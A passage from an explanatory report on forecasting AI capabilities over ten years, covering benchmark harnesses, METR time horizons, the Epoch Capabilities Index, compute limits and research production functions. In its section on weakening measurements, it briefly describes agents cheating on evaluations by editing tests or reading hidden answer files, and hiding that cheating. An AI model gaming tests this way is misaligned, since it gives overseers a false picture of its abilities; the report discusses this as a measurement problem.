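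A low score can be just as misleading. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. A company that tests for a dangerous ability with a poor harness could similarly conclude that its model is safer than it is.

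OpenAI's launch page for Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said the model was effectively at human parity on the benchmark. This is narrower than parity with humans in general, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

### A discovery with disputed credit

Biology has fewer quick checks than software. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) claimed a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 agent-hours. They picked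 out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to 20.

One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory experiments. Nobody has yet established what the newly found system does or shown that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary.

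It is also uncertain how much of the discovery was new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and an additional protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research contained essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

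Forecasters need to know whether Claude found the pattern without Mestre's material, which is a slightly different question from who deserves the credit. If it did, its search worked, even if Mestre got there first. If the material had somehow reached the model, the result would be much weaker evidence that Claude can make discoveries. Anthropic could help settle this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared anything.

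### Why one success is hard to extrapolate

Teams mostly publish their successes. On 5 May, two days into the Bun port, Sumner wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", as quoted in the personal blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*. Nine days later he adopted the code. If he had thrown it out, some programmers who had already found it online would have known. But he would have had little reason to write a detailed account, and few forecasters would have counted the attempt as a failure.

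A single success can also follow many failures. Suppose a system succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

At the compiler project's price, 30 attempts would cost about $600,000, which a well-resourced team can easily afford. Repeated attempts might suit someone trying to break into a computer network, because one success is enough and the attacker can tell when it has worked. A low success rate is therefore less of a barrier to some dangerous uses than to most commercial ones.

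The independence assumption matters a lot. Greenblatt points out that a 50% success rate usually reflects some tasks being too hard for the model more than random failure on each task. If a system always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is 10%, but thirty attempts at one of those nine will all fail.

Even a team that publishes every attempt may have made too few. Suppose a system succeeds in three trials out of three. To find the highest failure rate, f, that these results can't exclude at 95% confidence, set the chance of three straight successes to 5%:

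(1 − f)³ = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.63.

A system that fails 63% of the time would still succeed in all three of three trials about one time in twenty. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 10%, a team would need 29 successes in a row, and to bring it down to 1%, it would need 299.

More trials don't help if conditions later change. By 2023 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any professional, but an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against it. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

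Experts also set up the work in both software projects. Sumner had written the original Bun and knew which parts would be difficult. Carlini knew how to break up a problem that had stopped all 16 agents. Another user with the same model and budget might have achieved much less. This gap between experts and other users will probably shrink over a decade, as companies build experts' methods into their products. Sumner already used a standard feature of Anthropic's coding tool to coordinate his agents, and said he would otherwise have had to write that software himself.

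Finally, ability on one task may not carry over to another, even within computing. When Greenblatt gave agents an AI research task, they made progress equivalent to only a few days to a little over a week of work. The task involved improving something that experts had already optimised, and the agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Agents did months' worth of work on his software projects, so a forecaster who had seen only those projects would have expected far more progress on the research task.

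### From demonstration to routine use

Still, one success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who said in 2025 that AI agents could not write a compiler able to build Linux was wrong, however many attempts failed before Carlini's succeeded. Demonstrations have also often come before routine ability, which makes them useful as early warnings.

Carlini's project provides one of the few measurements of how long models took to improve at a task, because he had given the same task to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. About ten weeks later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could, though its remaining faults showed that the task was still not routine.

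Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed all six levels of one game. Five weeks later, Astra scored 99.9% across a whole set of games, using a harness with the same two features. In Go, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a free program of professional strength that needed only one GPU, in May 2018, about two years after AlphaGo beat Lee. By then, ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four leading professionals.

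Physical tasks have taken longer. Google's cars took about ten years to get from their first road test to driverless public rides. In 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube, but the hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time, and OpenAI later closed its robotics team.

These delays range from five weeks to about a decade, and the software tasks had the shortest ones. That fits Greenblatt's explanation, but there are few cases and the delays measure different things. To estimate a typical delay, someone would need to follow a representative set of demonstrations, including those that led to nothing. Nobody seems to have done this.

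### What a team should report

Another of Anthropic's biology projects comes closer to what forecasters need. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 different targets. Over 20% of all the designs worked, with success rates ranging from 0% on the worst target to 90% on the best. Anthropic also published the initial prompt and described the human involvement as minimal.

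Claude designed protein binders that worked against 14 of 15 targets in tests by two outside laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Readers at least know how many targets were tried, but the targets weren't a random sample. Anthropic chose mostly well-studied proteins so that it could compare its results with published ones. If the sample had been random, the result would rule out failure rates above about 28% at 95% confidence, whereas three successes out of three would rule out only those above 63%.

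Other teams could do the same, and also report how many attempts they abandoned and the total cost, including the failures. They should record how many hours people spent preparing, whether those people already knew the answer, and each time someone intervened. It would also help to know who wrote the tests, whether the model could have seen a solution in training, and how it performs with a standard harness. Running the same task on the team's older models, as Carlini did, would show how quickly the ability is improving.

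Teams could also announce their tasks before they start. If a team said in January that its agents would attempt ten named projects in June, with $20,000 for each, the results would be useful to forecasters even if nine of the projects failed.

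## Measured trends and what they imply over ten years

To measure a rate of progress, researchers have to give the same tasks to models released years apart and score them the same way. METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has done this with models going back to 2019. It reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon has grown from a few seconds to at least 16 hours. Many forecasters extend this trend, but a ten-year forecast depends greatly on which past years they fit it to.

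### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined two existing sets with 66 new short tasks. By January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from four file names, take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. A program can check the results.

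METR then times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It records the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it records four hours. If nobody has attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

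Next, each AI agent attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. It gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 0.6, the agent has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

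The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work unattended (METR, 2026). Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

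### The results since GPT-4

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
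| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version, added in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too close to the limit of the tasks |

The *doubling time*, or the time the horizon takes to double, depends on the starting date. In January 2026 METR put it at 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023 and 88.6 days for those since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. Changing the set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

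In March 2026, METR removed a penalty for steep curves that its software had included by mistake. The penalty had made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). The table's values up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

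METR released its newest results on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

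### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI collects scores from dozens of benchmarks and gives each model a single ability number, C. It also gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the scores. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, the scores of a model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one help place the two benchmarks on the same scale.

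Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167. An earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, found that growth had been about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

That speed-up may be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Results in both subjects are easy to check, and AI companies have targeted both in training. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test where models work without external tools. But that test had only about a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect.

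The ECI and the time horizon have risen together. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. This is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023, but it doesn't independently confirm that rate, because the rule came from models that METR had tested.

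A doubling, or a gain of five ECI points, may not always represent the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. The statistician William Fithian (2026) found a clear case of this in METR's data, which he describes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

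This could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, when the leading models were passing through that easy range. It can't explain the later rise in the horizon from one hour to about twelve between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, because all of that rise was above the easy range. The horizon doubled 3.6 times in those 346 days, or once every 97 days.

### How uncertain the rate is

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days apart. The horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320:

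log₂(320/60) ≈ 2.42 doublings, and 273/2.42 ≈ 113 days per doubling.

The intervals around the two horizons are consistent with very different growth rates. If the earlier model's horizon is 32 minutes, its lowest plausible value, and the later model's is 729 minutes, its highest, the doubling time is about 60 days. With the earlier model at its highest value, 106 minutes, and the later one at its lowest, 170 minutes, the doubling time is about 400 days.

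Those extremes are too far apart, partly because reaching either one would require both estimates to be badly wrong in opposite directions. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range would be roughly 72 to 259 days. But the errors aren't independent, because the two models attempted largely the same tasks. If METR happened to choose tasks that suit AI, both horizons are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is divided by the other. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the range would narrow to about 81 to 189 days.

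Some shared errors don't cancel. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This raises the horizons of the strongest models more than weaker ones, so growth looks faster than it was. The March correction also slows the measured growth. If it took the full 20% off the 320-minute estimate and nothing off the 60-minute one, the doubling time would rise from 113 days to 130.

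A longer period gives a more precise estimate of the doubling time, because the same error in a measured horizon is spread over more doublings. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, on the new tasks, is 107 to 161 days. Over short periods, the measurements may not distinguish clearly different models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on an online forum, points out that the horizon intervals for GPT-4 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the models came out more than a year apart.

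### Extending the trend by ten years

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and assumes that growth continues at a constant rate for ten years, or about 3,650 days. With the doubling time since 2019:

3,650/196.5 ≈ 18.6 doublings, and 2^18.6 ≈ 400,000.

With the doubling time since 2024:

3,650/88.6 ≈ 41.2 doublings, and 2^41.2 ≈ 2.5 trillion.

The first horizon would be 4.8 million hours, or 2,400 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The second would be 15 billion years of work, more than everyone now employed in the world could do in four years. The second forecast is about six million times as long as the first, and both use METR's own figures.

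Neither number describes a task that METR could set. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that doesn't split easily into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A project that takes 2,400 person-years, such as developing an aircraft, consists of many jobs that different people do at the same time. No one person could do it, so there is no human completion time to measure.

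The extrapolations leave the range of any single person's work fairly early:

| Human working time | At 196.5 days per doubling | At 88.6 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | Early 2028 | January 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Early 2030 | Late 2027 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | Late 2032 | Early 2029 |

The dates in the first two rows refer to work that someone could set and time, though at great expense. Beyond the last row, the horizon is only an extrapolated value and does not correspond to work anyone could time.

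Some researchers instead define the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate falls below that of people given the same task. This definition produced a meaningless number even sooner. Using METR's existing human results, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years. Assuming that better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate fell to 35.9 minutes. The projected date at which models would match people moved much less, from early to late 2026.

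Horizon growth might also become faster than exponential. Greenblatt, whose software projects showed how much agents gain from easy checks, thinks that each doubling becomes easier than the last once an agent can reliably notice and fix its own mistakes. If it could always do so, a longer task would only take it more time, and its horizon would be infinite. He estimated, in work published by Redwood Research, that the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks was already about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. An agent with an infinite horizon on easily checked tasks could still be bad at thinking of new ideas.

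### Where the measurements weaken

METR is running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In January the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None took longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives this as the reason for the wide interval around METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours.

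METR has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result substantially. When it excluded the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects noise in the measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could therefore raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

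Fitting a curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve was much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Cheating is harder to correct for. An agent might edit the tests or find the expected answer in a file it was not supposed to open. METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and then several people review them. If they miss some, the estimated time horizon will be too long. For example, if a model honestly solves 12 of the 31 long tasks and cheats undetected on four more, its measured success rate on those tasks rises from 39% to 52%. Agents that become better at hiding their cheating would therefore appear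 to be getting better at the tasks.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. With the example curve used earlier, where h is 12 hours and k is 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. That figure is too rough to take literally, but it illustrates that a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

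METR considers the trends for 50% and 80% success very similar. If so, a team that needs greater reliability would have to wait longer. When the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, it lags by 3.3 doublings, or 22 months at 196.5 days per doubling. An attacker who can try repeatedly might not have to wait.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are new to the project, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, who might need far longer than someone who already knows the code. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data and found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use, but the horizons themselves were very different.

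OpenAI and Google have begun to publish their agents' success rates on internal work. Naam calculates from these that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 80% horizons he infers from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also says that an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times faster than METR's human testers. If the full tenfold difference applied, the unexplained gap at OpenAI would shrink to a factor of about three, close to the factor of two or three that Greenblatt estimated in March.

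Naam argues that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months.

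The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so both views can be right, depending on how reliable the agents need to be. This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and the 80% values are extrapolations to tasks shorter than those in either group. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the 50% and 80% trends will stay parallel on real work.

### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

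The horizon grew while AI companies were rapidly increasing their computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if that increase slowed. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

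The elasticity of 0.454 implies that doubling training compute, with the same methods, makes the horizon about 37% longer. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, their product grows 14-fold. The horizon then grows by a factor of 14^0.454, or about 3.3, so it doubles about every seven months.

In the model, algorithmic efficiency also depends on computing power, because researchers need experiments to find better methods. Those methods may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so steady improvement requires a growing amount of compute for experiments. If a company splits its research compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, both terms in the brackets grow in line with the total. Halving the growth rate of research compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

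The researchers tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. As predicted, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. The relationship levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers did not consider the test decisive.

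One study's forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, under which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the old trend implies. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off in the study's test is real, the delays would be longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% would come seven years late instead of two.

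The model leaves out both human and AI research labour. Adding human researchers made little difference, since halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more hardware. If AI labour can substitute for experiments on a large scale, the projected delays are too long.

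Some evidence suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's internal models on the company's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

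This doesn't refute the model, which uses total research compute, not just the part spent on training. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

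### Limits on power, chips and capital

A team's computing power can't keep growing at today's rate for ten years, because there won't be enough electricity. Suppose a team uses one gigawatt today, quadruples its computing power every year and gets 40% more computation from each watt every year. Its electricity use would grow about 2.9-fold a year and, in the eighth year, exceed the world's present average consumption of around 3,500 gigawatts. Long before that, the team would have to wait for power stations, grid connections and transformers. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing power will slow because larger projects take longer to prepare.

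The limits over the next few years are less severe. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that power and chip supplies would probably allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. They expected power and chips to limit growth before training data did. So the evidence from suppliers is compatible with several more years of fast growth, but not with ten.

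A team's share of the world's chips can't keep rising. If a team with 12% of the world's AI computing power, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, quadruples its computing power every year while the world's total triples, it will need every AI chip in the world during the eighth year. After that, its computing power can't grow faster than the world's total.

Money may run short sooner than either, even if financing is not the immediate obstacle. If Anthropic's computing bill kept growing at its present rate, it would exceed the size of the world economy in the sixth year. OpenAI's own projections show a slowdown starting earlier, around 2028.

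A slowdown changes the ten-year forecast more than any of METR's corrections. Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year for four years and then by 50% a year for six. Under the proportional model, a doubling time of 196.5 days would lengthen to about 670 days once compute growth slows. The horizon would then grow about 1,700-fold over the decade instead of 400,000-fold, from 12 hours to roughly ten years of full-time work. With an initial doubling time of 88.6 days, the horizon would still grow 14-million-fold despite the same slowdown.

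## Economic models of how people, compute and time become progress

Economists use a *production function*, an equation that relates inputs to output, to estimate what would happen if a team had twice as many researchers, or the same researchers and half the chips. Extrapolating a trend can't answer such questions. For AI research, the output is usually the improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and the inputs are labour, computing power and time. Nobody has measured the parameters of these equations well, and over ten years a modest error in one parameter can change the forecast a hundredfold.

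### The Jones model

An elasticity that is the same at every scale appears in an equation as an exponent. If the speed of progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to staff, doubling the staff multiplies the speed by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, whether the team starts with ten people or ten thousand.

The economist Charles Jones used exponents like this in a 1995 model of how research drives economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply his model to AI:

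dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. It would be 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubled the rate of progress, but it is usually lower because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant θ (theta) covers everything else, including the researchers' skill and their computers.

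The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = θ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve, because they have already found the easier improvements. If β were zero, a fixed staff could maintain the same growth rate forever. If it were negative, ideas would get easier to find and growth would speed up without extra staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies which found that ideas get harder to find in every industry studied, from agriculture to semiconductors.

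### A ten-year case

For a team of fixed size, with efficiency starting at 1 and growing at an initial rate g, the model's solution is:

A(t) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 and that g is 1.1 a year. At a constant rate of 1.1, efficiency would triple every year, close to one published estimate for pretraining. The values of λ and β are only round numbers for illustration. After ten years:

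A(10) = (1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 10)² = 6.5² ≈ 42

If ideas did not get harder to find, efficiency would rise 60,000-fold. Because they do, the same researchers improve efficiency by less than 20% a year by the end of the decade.

A team ten times larger starts with a growth rate of 1.1 × √10, or about 3.48:

A(10) = (1 + 0.5 × 3.48 × 10)² ≈ 18.4² ≈ 338

The larger team ends with eight times the efficiency of the smaller one. The smaller team would need about 32 years in total to reach the same level, so the larger team progresses about three times as fast for ten times the payroll.

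Real teams also grow. If the smaller team doubled its staff every year, its efficiency would rise about 2,500-fold over the decade. To keep tripling its efficiency every year, it would have to triple its staff every year. At that rate, a company that began with 5,000 researchers would need about 300 million by the end of the decade.

The next table gives the efficiency after ten years for other values of λ and β, with the same initial growth rate for the smaller team.

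| | Original team | Ten times larger, λ = 0.25 | Ten times larger, λ = 0.5 | Ten times larger, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 198 | 1,200 | 8,800 | 73,000 |
| β = 0.5 | 42 | 116 | 338 | 1,000 |
| β = 1 | 12 | 21 | 36 | 63 |
| Years the original team needs to match it | – | 18 | 32 | 56 |

The larger team's result ranges from 21 to 73,000. The time it saves varies much less and doesn't depend on β. Both teams face the same increase in difficulty, so β affects how far they get but not how many years of the smaller team's work the larger team can do in ten years.

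### Published estimates

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β more easily than either number alone. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both double every year, the ratio is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. They cite estimates that the stock of chips grows 3.3 times a year and that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. If staff grows 2.5 times a year and all computing power grows as fast as the stock of chips, effort grows about threefold a year. The published growth rates for algorithmic efficiency, 2.5, 3.5 and 10 times a year, then give ratios of efficiency growth to effort growth of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1, with both measured in logarithms.

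The ratio matters because of what would happen if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better methods would let the company run more AI researchers, who would find better methods. In the simplest model, this cycle speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The published estimates fall on both sides. (Whether AI-driven research sustains its own acceleration today also depends on how much of the research AI can do.)

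Even if we knew the ratio exactly, the ten-year forecast would still be uncertain. A ratio of 1 is consistent with both λ = β = 0.25, where the original team reaches 198, and λ = β = 1, where it reaches 12.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates for the whole economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covering 1930 to 2015. They put β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. In both cases the ratio of λ to β is about 0.3, much lower than for AI. But A in these estimates is economy-wide productivity, so their β is of little use for forecasting an AI team's progress.

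The evidence on λ may carry over better, because it concerns how well people work in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one study with some evidence that λ is above 0.5. They also cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, who attributed about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers to average ability falling as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI system would not get less able as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them, but they may also think too much alike, which could lower λ.

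### Compute as a second input

The Jones model treats computing power as part of the constant θ, which is a serious omission for AI. Some of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency came from larger computers, because certain methods help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper discussed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, measured this effect. In one comparison, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed a sixth as much compute as the older LSTM to reach the same result in small training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations. At 10¹⁷ operations, it needed only one twenty-eighth as much.

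The 2025 paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the scales companies used, or about 3.5 times a year. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. If the original team in the worked example started with growth of 1.9 times a year instead of three, its efficiency after a decade would be 17 instead of 42.

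Forethought points out that this evidence covers pretraining and that later stages of training are much harder to measure. The evidence could also support a forecast of faster progress. If larger computers make new methods worth finding, a team with far more compute in 2034 might have more left to discover than we would expect from progress so far.

Once the model includes compute, it also needs an assumption about whether people can make up for a shortage of it. They could design experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would otherwise take large ones. Labour and compute are *substitutes* if this works well, and *complements* if every idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, in which case extra researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips.

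Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). One common formula for research effort F, from compute K and labour L with equal weights, is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Values of σ above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L). Suppose that a team starts with one unit of each input and adds only labour:

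| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The first two rows of the table give broadly similar results for a tenfold increase in staff, but not for a hundredfold increase. Laboratories can't hire a hundred times as many people, but they might one day reach that scale by using AI systems as researchers.

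### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the rental price of computing power and how much computing power the company used for research.

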